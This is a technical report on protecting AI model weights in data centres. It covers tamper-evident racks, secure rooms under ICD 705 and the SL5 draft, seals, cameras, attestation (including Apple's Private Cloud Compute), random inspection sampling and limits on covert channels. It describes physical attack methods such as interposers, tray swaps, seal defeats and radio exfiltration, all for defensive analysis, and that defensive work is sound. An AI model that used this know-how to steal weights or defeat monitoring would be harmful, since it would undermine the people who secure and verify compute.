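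5. An inspector compares the tray with photographs of an unaltered one and checks under the memory modules. The machine then produces a new attestation, but this would not reveal an interposer, and a tired inspector could miss one too. Having different staff re-examine a random sample of trays would show how often this happens.

6. The pair closes the rack, attaches new numbered seals and resets the lid switches. Seals offer little protection if an insider can obtain blank ones or if nobody checks the numbers later. If the enclosure has a mesh that the repair has broken, the owner has to replace it.

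7. The sensors record a new baseline, and only then does the operator load new secrets. Staat and colleagues count this ability to start afresh as an advantage of radio sensing over meshes. The baseline has to cover normal changes in workload. An acceptance test like Reflection's would be a convenient time to record it, since the test puts the accelerators, CPUs and links under heavy load. If the technician has hidden a device inside, however, the sensor will accept it as normal. Comparing the new baseline with the old one may not expose the device, because a legitimate replacement part changes the echoes too.

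During a repair, the operator has to switch off the alarm on the affected tray. The alarms on the other trays should stay on, and the affected tray's alarm should switch back on automatically when the approved time runs out. Otherwise, if the operator forgot to switch it back on, someone could return to the tray that night without setting it off.

The company with one rack in a shared hall can expect a false alarm about every three years at the rate used above, so it should choose automatic erasure and accept an occasional interruption. Without spares, accelerator faults alone would bring a technician to the rack three or four times a year. Leaving two trays in reserve would mean fewer visits, and the company could send one of its own engineers on each visit as the second person.

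## Securing the data-centre floor and building

Repairs bring people to a rack several times a year, so its owner also needs to control the room where they work. A secure room can raise the alarm earlier than a locked rack, which gives no warning until somebody touches it. The room also limits who can approach the racks and what they can carry, and it protects the equipment between them, including storage servers. These servers hold checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training to recover from a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of existing standards, notes that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

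If the room is the protected boundary, every wall, door, and opening for pipes or cables has to keep intruders out or show that they came in.

### The US rules for intelligence rooms

The best-established model comes from the US intelligence agencies. Since 2010, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) has governed the rooms and buildings where staff handle "sensitive compartmented information", a category of closely guarded intelligence. The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) sets out the general requirements, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the building details.

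The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a complete, permanent shell. Builders may not anchor the walls to a raised floor or a false ceiling, and any break-in must leave visible evidence, even in the hidden spaces above and below. Many shared data centres separate tenants with wire cages instead. A cage on a raised floor would not meet these requirements, because an intruder could lift a floor tile outside the cage and crawl under the mesh. A company with one rack in a shared hall would need full-height walls around that rack.

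The lightest wall that the National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests has three layers of plasterboard, each 16 millimetres thick, on metal or wooden studs. Stronger versions add steel mesh or plywood, and in rooms abroad these are meant to hold off a forced entry for five minutes. A vault needs 20 centimetres of reinforced concrete or welded steel plates six millimetres thick. Owners may also use an existing brick or concrete wall if it is strong enough, so in many data halls most of the work would go into the doors and openings.

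Each room has one main entrance, and every door has an alarm. A duct opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres) needs steel bars or a grille, unless it is less than six inches across in one direction. This rule keeps people out but does not stop probes. At the flow rate calculated earlier, a pipe 17 centimetres wide could carry the water for eight Rubin racks, and its opening would be little more than a third of the 96-square-inch limit. An intruder could push a thin probe into such a pipe, although the probe would have to travel several metres to reach a chip.

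The sensors look for people too. The Intelligence Community's standard requires them to detect unauthorised human entry, whether attempted or successful.

### Five minutes or fifteen

Under the rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock all secret material in approved safes when they leave (closed storage), or within five minutes if material stays outside the safes (open storage). An official can extend the five-minute limit to 15 if the room has "security in depth", meaning at least one outer layer, such as a fenced compound or a controlled building, that makes someone more likely to notice an intruder early.

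An AI rack is closer to open storage, because the weights stay in HBM day and night and nobody can lock a running rack in a safe. Many large data centres have fences and controlled entrances, so they might qualify for the 15-minute response limit. That limit is too long for a Rubin rack, because an intruder can swap a tray in about five minutes.

Guards can stop an intruder only if they arrive before the intruder finishes, so only delays after the alarm help them. As Thiergart and colleagues summarise the rules, sensors cover the entry points and detect motion inside the room. Someone who cuts through a wall might therefore set off no alarm until they are inside, and the wall would add no useful delay. If a locked steel cover on the rack then holds for ten minutes, guards who take 15 minutes to arrive will be five minutes too late. With that response time, the room needs stronger racks, vibration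 sensors that detect the first blow on the wall, or automatic erasure.

Automatic erasure is practical at the false-alarm rate used earlier, so the alarm in a room of eight racks could erase the weights on all 576 accelerators whenever it detects someone outside an approved visit. Erasure could finish before the intruder crosses the floor.

### How the SL5 draft adapts the rules

Thiergart and colleagues base the physical part of their draft standard on ICD 705. They have in mind state attackers whose operations are comparable to those of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

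The draft divides buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones. Every machine with a network connection to protected information has to be in a Red Zone. Black Zones have no such connection, even if they share a building with a Red Zone. A remote office where researchers log in to the protected network is also a Red Zone, so an AI company would have to rebuild some of its offices as well as its data halls.

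Weight Enclaves, located within the Red Zones, contain the machines that work directly with the model weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and its machines run only tested and signed software. The draft limits how fast data can leave an enclave over the network, so larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Some drives will therefore leave the building legitimately, and guards need a way to tell them from stolen ones.

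People enter and leave a Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, more than one type of identity check, and sensors that detect anyone following a colleague in. Only staff with the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Staff at that level must continuously escort everyone else, including a vendor's engineers, and the operator must log everything done by the people they escort.

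Some of these rules could conflict with other protections. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones. The camera ban appears in a rule about videoconferencing equipment, so it is unclear whether it covers a wired security camera above a rack. Radio sensing inside a tray would probably need an exception. The Intelligence Community's standard allows a radio transmitter only if a qualified expert has found the risk low and the responsible official approves.

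Current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group behind the draft.

#### Does a Weight Enclave need its own rack, room or building?

The draft leaves this question open, but repairs are a good reason to prefer small rooms, because motion sensors are useful only while a room is empty. The company with 2,000 racks has about 20 accelerator faults a day. If all the racks are in one hall and each fault needs a visit, technicians will be there so often that the operator can rarely switch the sensors on. With 250 rooms of eight racks, each room would need a repair about every 13 days, and its sensors could stay on the rest of the time.

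Separating enclaves only by rack would be cheaper, but anyone who needs access to one rack could then stand beside all the others. A separate building gives guards more warning, but it doesn't keep technicians away from racks they have no reason to visit.

The draft also leaves open how far Red Zones must have separate power, cooling and fire suppression, a question that matters more when rooms are small. If 250 rooms share one water system, a single contractor may need access to pipes that run into all of them.

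#### Can a company certify its own room?

Under the government rules, an accrediting official approves a room's design before construction and accredits the room afterwards. A site security manager inspects the work and has three business days to report violations to that official. The SL5 draft lets the company's chief security officer or its site security manager act as the accrediting authority, so a site security manager could end up reporting violations to themselves.

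Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification may be good enough for a company that protects its own weights, since it would suffer from any theft. Even then, a security officer may find it hard to reject a new hall that the company urgently needs. For a customer or a regulator, the operator's own certificate is weak evidence.

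Buyers of modular data centres should be careful for a similar reason. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that prefabricated rooms may need changes before they can be accredited, even if manufacturers advertise otherwise.

### What other 2026 proposals say about tampering

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that protect finished models against the most advanced states. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, analyses threats to the computers in an AI data centre. The table compares how these two papers, the SL5 draft and the Foundation for American Innovation's study treat physical tampering.

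| Proposal | What it asks for | What it leaves unspecified or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Rooms based on ICD 705, plus tamper protection wherever confidential data is in plaintext | Which sensors or enclosures to use |
| RAND | A purpose-built facility with restricted physical access | Its summary does not specify sensors or enclosures |
| Guo and Tomlinson | A hardware root of trust and confidential computing | Site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel |
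| Foundation for American Innovation | More attention to physical attacks and electromagnetic leakage | Its summary makes no near-term recommendation on tampering with racks |

RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND judges that companies could build such a facility today with proven technology. But it recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most other work.

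Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe similar choices. They started from the losses an owner wants to prevent, listed every step in the data centre's work, and removed the unnecessary ones. Their design has very few people on site and restricts what may be brought in, and they accept that the service will sometimes be slow or interrupted.

Accepting interruptions also improves physical security, because repairs can wait and technicians can enter the room less often. At a 5% annual failure rate, a room of eight racks with 576 accelerators has about 29 accelerator faults a year. Quarterly repairs would cut the number of visits from as many as 29 a year to four. About seven accelerators will have failed by the end of each quarter. If each one disables its tray of four, 28 accelerators will be out of use, or about 5% of the total. A company that sells a round-the-clock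 service might not accept this, but a government agency that runs one critical model could.

Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves the building and its staff to a separate initiative. NIST may eventually cover them, since a NIST workshop on AI data centres lists facility construction and physical and personnel security among its topics. The draft names insiders and altered hardware as threats and mentions tampering with physical infrastructure as a risk of sharing a data centre, but its recommendations do not include seals, tamper sensors or enclosures.

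The draft also overstates the protection offered by confidential computing, which it describes as keeping data encrypted and isolated from the data centre's operators. The 2025 interposer attacks defeated this protection on server CPUs. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, and public comments closed on 25 September 2026.

The Foundation for American Innovation examined how well widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, fit a data centre that one company owns and uses to train AI models. It concluded that the standards were not designed for this purpose. Outside classified settings, data-centre standards rarely call for strong enough controls on electromagnetic leakage. The study's near-term recommendations cover checkpoints, management networks and incident-response plans, none of which would stop an interposer.

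### Testing the room against four attackers

#### An authorised insider

The room's locks and sensors do little against someone authorised to be there, so the main protection is having a second person present. It is much harder to open the wrong tray or pocket a drive in front of an honest colleague.

Choosing the pairs at random makes collusion less likely. Suppose 20 people have the top vetting level and a foreign state has recruited two of them. There are 190 possible pairs, so in a room with 29 repairs a year, random selection gives the two recruits about a 14% chance of going in together at least once that year. If staff can choose their own partners, the two can go in together on the next repair.

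The operator still needs sensors on the racks and trays, because they register which tray somebody opened and don't depend on a colleague's honesty or attention. Someone other than the two technicians has to control the sensors, or the technicians could switch them off.

#### A contractor servicing pipes

A room works well against a malicious contractor, especially one who never has to enter it. If the owner places the pumps, valves and heat exchangers outside the walls, the contractor could shut down the cooling but could not reach a server tray. A shutdown may still be serious. Guo and Tomlinson note that attacks on power and cooling can put a data centre out of service.

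Pipes inside the room will sometimes leak, and a contractor may have to enter to repair them. Under the SL5 draft, the contractor would need a continuous escort, but the escort might be busy protecting equipment from the water. A dishonest contractor could also cause a leak to gain entry. The owner should therefore decide in advance whether to erase the nearest racks before an emergency crew enters. Locked racks with sensors on their doors and trays address most of the remaining risk, because the contractor has no reason to open a rack and any opening can trigger an alarm.

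#### Equipment altered before delivery

Guards will let in a server or power shelf that was tampered with before delivery because it arrives with the right paperwork, and the building's walls then protect it along with the owner's data. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, warns that attackers may also alter cables and cooling equipment before installation.

The room can still limit what the device does. If the room blocks radio signals and the racks have no outside network connection, a hidden recorder has to store its data until somebody collects it. A faulty part returned to the manufacturer under warranty would be a convenient way to get the data out. The owner can prevent this by destroying failed parts on site and giving up the refund. But destroying parts does not stop a device that corrupts the model's answers or weakens its encryption.

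The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and at intervals afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These methods are more likely to find an extra circuit board than a small change inside a chip, so guarding against altered equipment still requires protection fitted at the factory, either in the chip package or on the tray.

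Somebody could also alter the building itself, so the Intelligence Community's standard requires a construction security plan, protection for the drawings, and US construction companies whose workers are US citizens or permanent residents. A company that buys a finished hall may be unable to find out who worked on it. It can still inspect the walls, but IAPS considers adding security features later to be more complicated and expensive than including them from the start.

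#### An operator who is the adversary

A hostile operator controls the room's alarms and visitor records and chooses who receives the top vetting level. Under self-certification, it also chooses who approves the room. Two-person access does not protect the customer if both people work for the operator. Thicker walls could help the operator, because fewer outsiders would see what happens inside.

A secured room helps check an untrusted operator if an outsider controls some of its sensors or can inspect it without warning. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check how such an operator uses its accelerators. It combines physical monitoring with cutting the machines off from outside networks, wiping their memory, and repeating some of their computations on other hardware.

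Without such outside control, customers and regulators still need a rack, tray or chip enclosure that the operator cannot switch off. The operator can study the enclosure for as long as it likes, so the designers can't count on guards arriving after five minutes, or at all.

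## Proving to outsiders that hardware was not opened

An operator can send someone to look when an alarm goes off, but a customer in another city, an auditor or a treaty partner learns of the alarm only if the operator reports it. A dishonest operator could switch off the sensor for a few hours and report no alarms. Even an honest operator may be forbidden to disclose what happened. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes national security letters, US government demands for records that come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

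To verify that hardware was not opened, outsiders need physical evidence that the operator cannot alter without detection. Attestation is not enough, because it covers only firmware and software, and an attacker with a stolen signing key can forge it.

### Evidence from the factory to the rack

An intruder needs only one unobserved moment to fit an interposer, so the evidence has to cover the machine's whole life.

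| Stage | Evidence | What a gap would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A unique key in each chip, with serial numbers and images of the other parts | An altered part starts out with a clean record |
| Transit | Tamper-evident packaging and a signature at every handover | Somebody opens the server on the way |
| Installation | A comparison with the factory's records before the machine receives any secrets | A swapped or altered server enters service |
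| Operation | Sensors, cameras and door records that the operator cannot change | A technician opens the server after the checks |
| Inspection | Outsiders examine machines that they choose at random | Failures at the other stages go unnoticed |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how rival states could guard against tampering with a security chip that monitors an accelerator before it reaches a buyer. Each major bloc would keep a representative in the factory. The chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging and be randomly assigned to testing sites. Testers would examine about one finished device in 1,000 in detail and check that it disables itself when someone tampers with it. If an attacker had added 1,000 altered devices, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Buyers would then receive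 randomly assigned devices, so the attacker could not arrange to buy the altered ones.

An inspector also has to know that the server in the rack is the one that left the factory. A serial number on a sticker is easy to copy. A key inside the accelerator is much harder to copy, but it identifies only the accelerator, which somebody could have moved to a doctored circuit board. The inspector therefore needs images of the board as well as the key.

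### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long dealt with a similar problem. Its inspectors visit a nuclear site, leave, and need to know on their return whether anyone has touched the material. They can't rely on the site's owner to tell them, because the owner might be the one who tampered with it.

The IAEA's traditional seal is a coin-sized device of copper and brass, in use since the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire around a container and through the seal's metal base, then snaps on a cap. Both parts have unique markings on their inner surfaces, so a substitute would not match. According to the IAEA's *Small device, big effect*, the inspector later examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters for verification. If the seal is intact, the inspector can rely on what an earlier visit established,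 which the agency calls continuity of knowledge.

Intruders can falsify the evidence a seal provides. The Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, showed this over many years of attacking seals. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia studied 94 seals, and protecting computer hardware was one of their concerns. Los Alamos reported that the team defeated every seal it examined, taking on average between three seconds and two hours and four minutes. Most attacks involved opening the seal, closing it again and repairing the damage. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it.

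These results matter for nuclear inspectors too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* covers 244 seals, about 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. The attackers were well practised, and a first attempt on an unfamiliar seal would take longer, but a hostile operator has plenty of time to practise. If defeating the seal on an AI rack took four minutes and swapping a tray took five, the whole job would take nine minutes.

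The IAEA has since adopted a new seal, the field verifiable passive seal, which inspectors can check with a handheld reader, so they can react to a suspicious seal while still at the site. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use*, expected that checking seals in the field would make inspectors' work more timely. A faster check does not by itself make a seal harder to defeat, and the Los Alamos tests do not show how hard the new seal is to defeat because they predate it.

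Johnston, Warner and colleagues at Los Alamos also recommended, in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, having people try to defeat the protection before inspectors rely on it, and taking the threat from insiders more seriously. The team developed "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve a trace of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove the trace. An anti-evidence seal stores a secret and erases it when somebody opens the seal, so the intruder would have to recreate the erased secret. PUF enclosures work on a similar principle.

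Cameras fill some of the gaps that seals leave. The IAEA installs cameras that photograph an area at intervals between inspections, and it says it also uses seals to protect its own equipment on site. In a data centre, the interval has to be shorter than the attack. A camera that takes a picture every minute would photograph a five-minute tray swap about five times, but one with a ten-minute interval would miss half of such swaps.

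A camera can cryptographically sign its pictures so that nobody can replace them later. But a signature would not reveal that somebody had put a photograph of an undisturbed rack in front of the lens. A second camera watching the first would make this trick harder.

### Aarne's proposal for a verifiable data centre

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining these kinds of evidence with attestation. Processors, accelerators and network chips can already each prove their own identity and which firmware they run. Aarne would extend this to the whole data centre and link it to tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access and door controls that they can verify.

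The customer can detect tampering by comparing the door, camera and attestation records. Suppose a network card in rack 14 fails at night. The door record shows two badges at 02:10, the camera shows two people replacing a card, and at 02:40 the tray's attestation includes a card with a new identity. All three records match the repair order. If the attestation had changed but the door record showed no visit, the customer would know something was wrong. An interposer would not change the attestation, but the camera would record the visit to install it, and no repair order would match that visit.

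A technician could still fit the interposer during a genuine repair and reseal the rack afterwards. An operator that holds the camera's signing keys could also sign a false recording, so an outsider has to set up the camera and be able to notice missing pictures.

Aarne argues that such a data centre would have commercial value, because operators could prove to customers and regulators that they meet security requirements from moment to moment. They could also prove facts about a model, such as its general architecture, without revealing its weights. But parts of the technology still need development. There are also no precise standards, and Aarne points out that without them regulators cannot require the technology and states cannot make agreements about it.

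### How Apple checks its own servers

Apple has built a large part of this chain for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a commercial service that answers requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone or Mac. The servers have to process each request unencrypted, and Apple promises that not even its own staff can read it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of the system, plans for a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server who may be able to extract data from it during processing.

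At the factory, Apple lists the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys, which depend on an identity built into its chip, only after these checks. A customer's device will not send data to a server without a valid certificate.

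The order of these steps is sensible because Apple takes the images before it closes the case, which gives the receiving teams a reference that predates transport. The certificate ensures that a server that skipped the checks receives no data. The arrangement is less convincing for the years after arrival, because Apple's overview describes the outside observer only as part of the arrival process and does not explain what the tamper switch does when somebody opens the case.

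An audit provides some independent evidence. Ernst & Young (2026) examined how Apple approved PCC servers between May 2025 and April 2026 and judged the controls effective. Each server must pass five checks, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing certificates. The process also includes a check that the hardware security modules that sign the certificates have not issued any outside the approved sessions. It requires a chain of custody over the hardware's entire life.

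Ernst & Young's audit did not cover the guards and locks at the three companies that rent data-centre space to Apple. Apple reviews audit reports about those companies once a year. It expects the companies to film the access points to the servers and keep the images for 90 days, but Ernst & Young did not test whether they do. Apple commissioned the audit, and only Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its security research programme may rely on the report. Ordinary iPhone owners may read it under certain conditions but not rely on it.

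#### Limiting what one opened server reveals

Apple also assumes that some tampering will escape detection, so it uses a method it calls target diffusion to make a single opened server less useful to an attacker. A customer's device removes identifying information from the part of the request that Apple's routing equipment can read, and another company's relay hides the device's internet address. The routing equipment then selects a small group of servers without information that identifies the customer, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

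Suppose PCC had 1,000 servers and each request went to a group of five. An attacker who had opened one server could decrypt about 0.5% of requests but could not choose whose. To follow one person, the attacker would have to open a large share of the servers, which makes discovery more likely. Spreading requests this way protects users' data because each server handles only a fraction of it, but it does not protect model weights, because a server that runs the whole model holds all of them.

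### What replaces the sealed server in Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA accelerators, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chip. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple makes the same promises to users as before but describes different evidence for them.

| | Apple's own servers | Servers in Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
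| Hardware record | Images and a parts list from the factory | An append-only ledger of all the hardware in the fleet |
| Proof of identity | A certificate for keys that depend on the Apple chip | Attestation from at least two independent vendors, for components that could leak user data |
| Protection of the case | A seal and a tamper switch | None announced |
| Physical security on site | Apple or the company that rents it space | Google |
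| Audit of server approval | Ernst & Young, up to April 2026 | Not covered, because the service came later |

The ledger, the double attestation, and Google's own guards and locks take the place of the sealed server. The ledger is append-only, meaning that anyone can check whether an earlier entry has changed or disappeared. If Apple accepts only servers on the ledger, an attacker can't use a stolen key to pass off a machine at home as part of the fleet. InfoQ (2026) stresses that Apple keeps this record itself instead of relying on Google's attestation.

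Attestation from two vendors also helps, because an attacker who extracted Intel's signing key from a server could forge Intel's part of the evidence but would still need a valid signature from the other vendor. InfoQ concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the verification.

That conclusion is reasonable for forged signatures but too broad for physical attacks. If somebody fits an interposer to a genuine server listed on the ledger, every vendor can still correctly confirm its own chip and firmware. The attacker would also need control of the server's operating system to repeat the 2025 attack on DDR5 memory, and Apple makes this harder by also verifying the host's software. But only physical protection would prevent or reveal the installation of the device, and the user depends on Google for that protection.

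Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish a more detailed security guide later in 2026. Judging by the announcement, the Google version protects better against a dishonest chip vendor but provides weaker proof that nobody has opened the server.

### Statements about who holds the machine

Other companies are trying to add the missing information to attestation itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls for a signed statement, linked to the attestation, about who controls the hardware and whether it is protected from tampering. Chip vendors cannot provide such a statement, because they don't know where a machine is after they sell it.

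Amazon and Microsoft sign evidence that a workload is running in their clouds. The essay found no such signature for Google's confidential virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a suitable server in a basement and produce an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix. The missing signature may be one reason Apple's own ledger is useful.

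Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Attestations from Intel servers contain an identifier for the machine, and the operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with that identifier. The customer checks both Intel's signature and the operator's. A forged attestation from an attacker's own machine would fail because no trusted operator has endorsed that machine. If an operator suspects that someone has stolen a key, a factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the design but not the tools to use it, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

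Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, relies on human witnesses rather than the operator's signature to check that a particular machine is under a particular provider's control. Each processor needs its own check, which shows only what the witnesses saw that day. The project also plans a level with continuous monitoring, but only the witness checks are in use.

The customer has to trust whoever makes the statement. With Intel's scheme, this is the operator. The operator's signature shows who has the machine but includes no tamper-sensor reading, so a hostile operator could fit an interposer and still truthfully sign that it has the machine. With Proof of Cloud, the customer has to trust the witnesses, and then the provider once the witnesses leave. A reader of the essay objected that this all amounts to trusting the big cloud companies. The author largely accepts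 this for today's hardware, and adds that a government with power over the operator remains a threat.

Using several operators makes altered results easier to detect but secrets harder to protect. If five operators run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has altered the result. But if all five hold the same secret, any of them can leak it. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all five are compromised, leaving no honest operator to reveal an altered result, is about one in three million. The chance that at least one is compromised and can leak the secret is about 23%.

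### How many racks to inspect

Inspectors who don't trust an operator's records can open machines themselves, but not all of them. Suppose a site has 1,000 racks, 20 of them altered, and inspectors choose 100 at random. The chance that the first rack is unaltered is 980/1,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 979/999, and so on. Multiplying all 100 fractions gives a 12% chance of finding no altered racks, and so an 88% chance of finding at least one.

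This assumes that they recognise every alteration they see. If they miss half, the chance falls to 64%.

| Racks inspected out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of 20 altered racks | Chance if each inspection misses half of the alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 88% | 64% |
| 300 | More than 99% | 96% |

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives a simpler formula. If a fraction *p* of the machines is altered and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

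*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula gives 87% for this example, or 63% if half the alterations go unnoticed. Both figures are slightly low because the formula treats inspectors as if they could pick the same rack twice.

The 64% also depends on inspectors missing alterations at random, for example because they are tired. But an attacker is likely to use the same method in all 20 racks. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors can't recognise that method at all, their chance of finding any alteration is only 44%, and checking every rack would raise it to no more than 50%. In that case, inspecting each rack more thoroughly would help more than inspecting more racks.

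MIRI suggests checking most machines superficially and fewer in depth. Opening a server requires downtime but can reveal undeclared drives, and X-rays can show parts that differ from the official design. Taking ten racks apart destructively would ruin hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. If 20 of 1,000 racks had been altered, those ten would include an altered one only 18% of the time. Destructive inspection makes more sense for racks already under suspicion, or for a few cheap parts that could hide a device.

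Inspectors also have to keep operators from replacing altered trays once they know which racks will be inspected. A tray swap takes about five minutes, so a few hours' notice would be enough to replace many of them. Inspectors should announce each choice at the rack, or already have seals and cameras in place that would show any change after the announcement.

### Is tamper evidence enough between states?

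Two states that agree to limit their use of AI accelerators could accept tamper evidence or insist on hardware that disables itself when opened. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues for tamper evidence, following the IAEA's model.

Ansari argues that the protection needed depends on who is attacking. Companies that want to avoid licence costs will mostly try to change firmware or exploit mistakes in the licence check. Well-funded non-state groups can attack some chips physically, for example by disturbing their voltage. States can open chips and rewire their circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for them. Protection therefore only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leave traces that inspectors can find if a state attacks its own chips.

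The sampling arithmetic supports inspection when cheating requires many machines. Ansari also rates inspection as deployable now, while attestation good enough for a treaty still needs research.

The argument against relying on tamper evidence is that it does not deter adversaries who are willing to be caught. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, evading the rules could bring significant economic or military advantages, and a government might think these worth being caught for. A state that opened 100,000 accelerators could start using them for a forbidden training run long before other governments had agreed on a response.

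Tamper evidence can also fail without any visible break. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture a more serious state threat than tampering with individual chips, because it affects an entire production run. Inspectors would then find no difference between a chip and their reference chip, because both would have the same backdoor.

The disagreement is largely about what happens after tampering is discovered. Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter detectable attacks by threatening retaliation. If they are right, and inspections are frequent enough, tamper evidence can support a limit on large training runs. Holding a state to an agreement it has decided to leave requires hardware that itself responds to tampering. States would then have to accept that a false alarm, or a flaw hidden by a rival, could disable their accelerators.

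Aarne and Petrie suggest ways for rival blocs to trust such hardware. Each bloc could build its own enclosure, with one inside the other, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Or each could build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. They would not have the blocs build each other's security chips, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the chip that let it restrict its rival's accelerators.

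### Defences that outsiders could add to an existing site

New accelerators may take years to arrive, so MIRI examines what outsiders could install around existing ones. In its scenario, a state or company owns the data centre and has agreed to monitoring, but will cheat if it expects to escape detection. Outside inspectors attach network taps, which copy the traffic on the cables. Inspectors could use the copies to check, for example, whether the site runs only approved models.

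The inspectors then need to know that almost no data is bypassing the taps, but they don't need to know everything inside the servers. Confirming this is difficult because data can travel by radio, through power cables, or as vibrations in metal and cooling water. MIRI cites an experiment in which researchers used ordinary computer memory as a radio transmitter to send 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete.

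MIRI aims to limit hidden communication to a few thousand bits per second rather than block it entirely. At 5,000 bits per second, sending out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about three and a half years. A trillion-parameter model would take about 50 years.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the upper limit for such a channel:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

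*C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Inspectors can lower *S* with metal walls and filters, and raise *N* by transmitting noise. To limit a one-gigahertz radio channel to 1,000 bits per second, they must keep the hidden signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Because they generate the noise, they can subtract it from their own measurements and still listen for hidden transmitters.

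The example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with more metal sheets between them. Filters on the power cables block most hidden signals. Cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank, which interrupts vibrations and leaves no continuous pipe that could hide a cable. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor. The inspectors could also cast their own electronics in clear resin with reflective particles, record where the particles lie, and compare the pattern later.

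This would make tamper evidence more useful in an untrusted data centre, because an operator who altered a server would also need a way to get the results out, and inspectors might find any additional device or hole. The design does not protect secrets from the operator, who owns the servers, or constrain an operator who openly expels the inspectors. A technician can also bypass all the filters by carrying a drive in a pocket, so the site still needs guards and searches that the operator does not control. MIRI based its assessment on three weeks of research and expects that members of an agreement would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before trusting such a design.

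## Comparing the costs

The cost per rack of sealing racks, guarding rooms and bringing in inspectors differs greatly between a site with one rack and a site with thousands. Some of the prices below come from purchase orders, official fees or analysts. The rest are marked as assumptions, and an owner should replace them with real quotes.

### What an AI rack costs

NVIDIA has never confirmed a list price for its 72-accelerator racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, which gives quotes of $5 million to $7 million for a Vera Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million, with each accelerator at $55,000. 卜's Chinese news article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports a figure of $9.1 million from the research firm Bernstein, which expects the price of high-bandwidth memory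 to roughly triple by 2027. The calculations below assume $8 million per rack.

The evidence is better for the previous generation. *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), from the investment newsletter Data Gravity, reviewed purchase orders for Blackwell Ultra racks at just under $5 million each, or about $5.7 million installed. Tom's Hardware's source had put the same rack at $6 million to $6.5 million, so reported prices can be well above what buyers pay.

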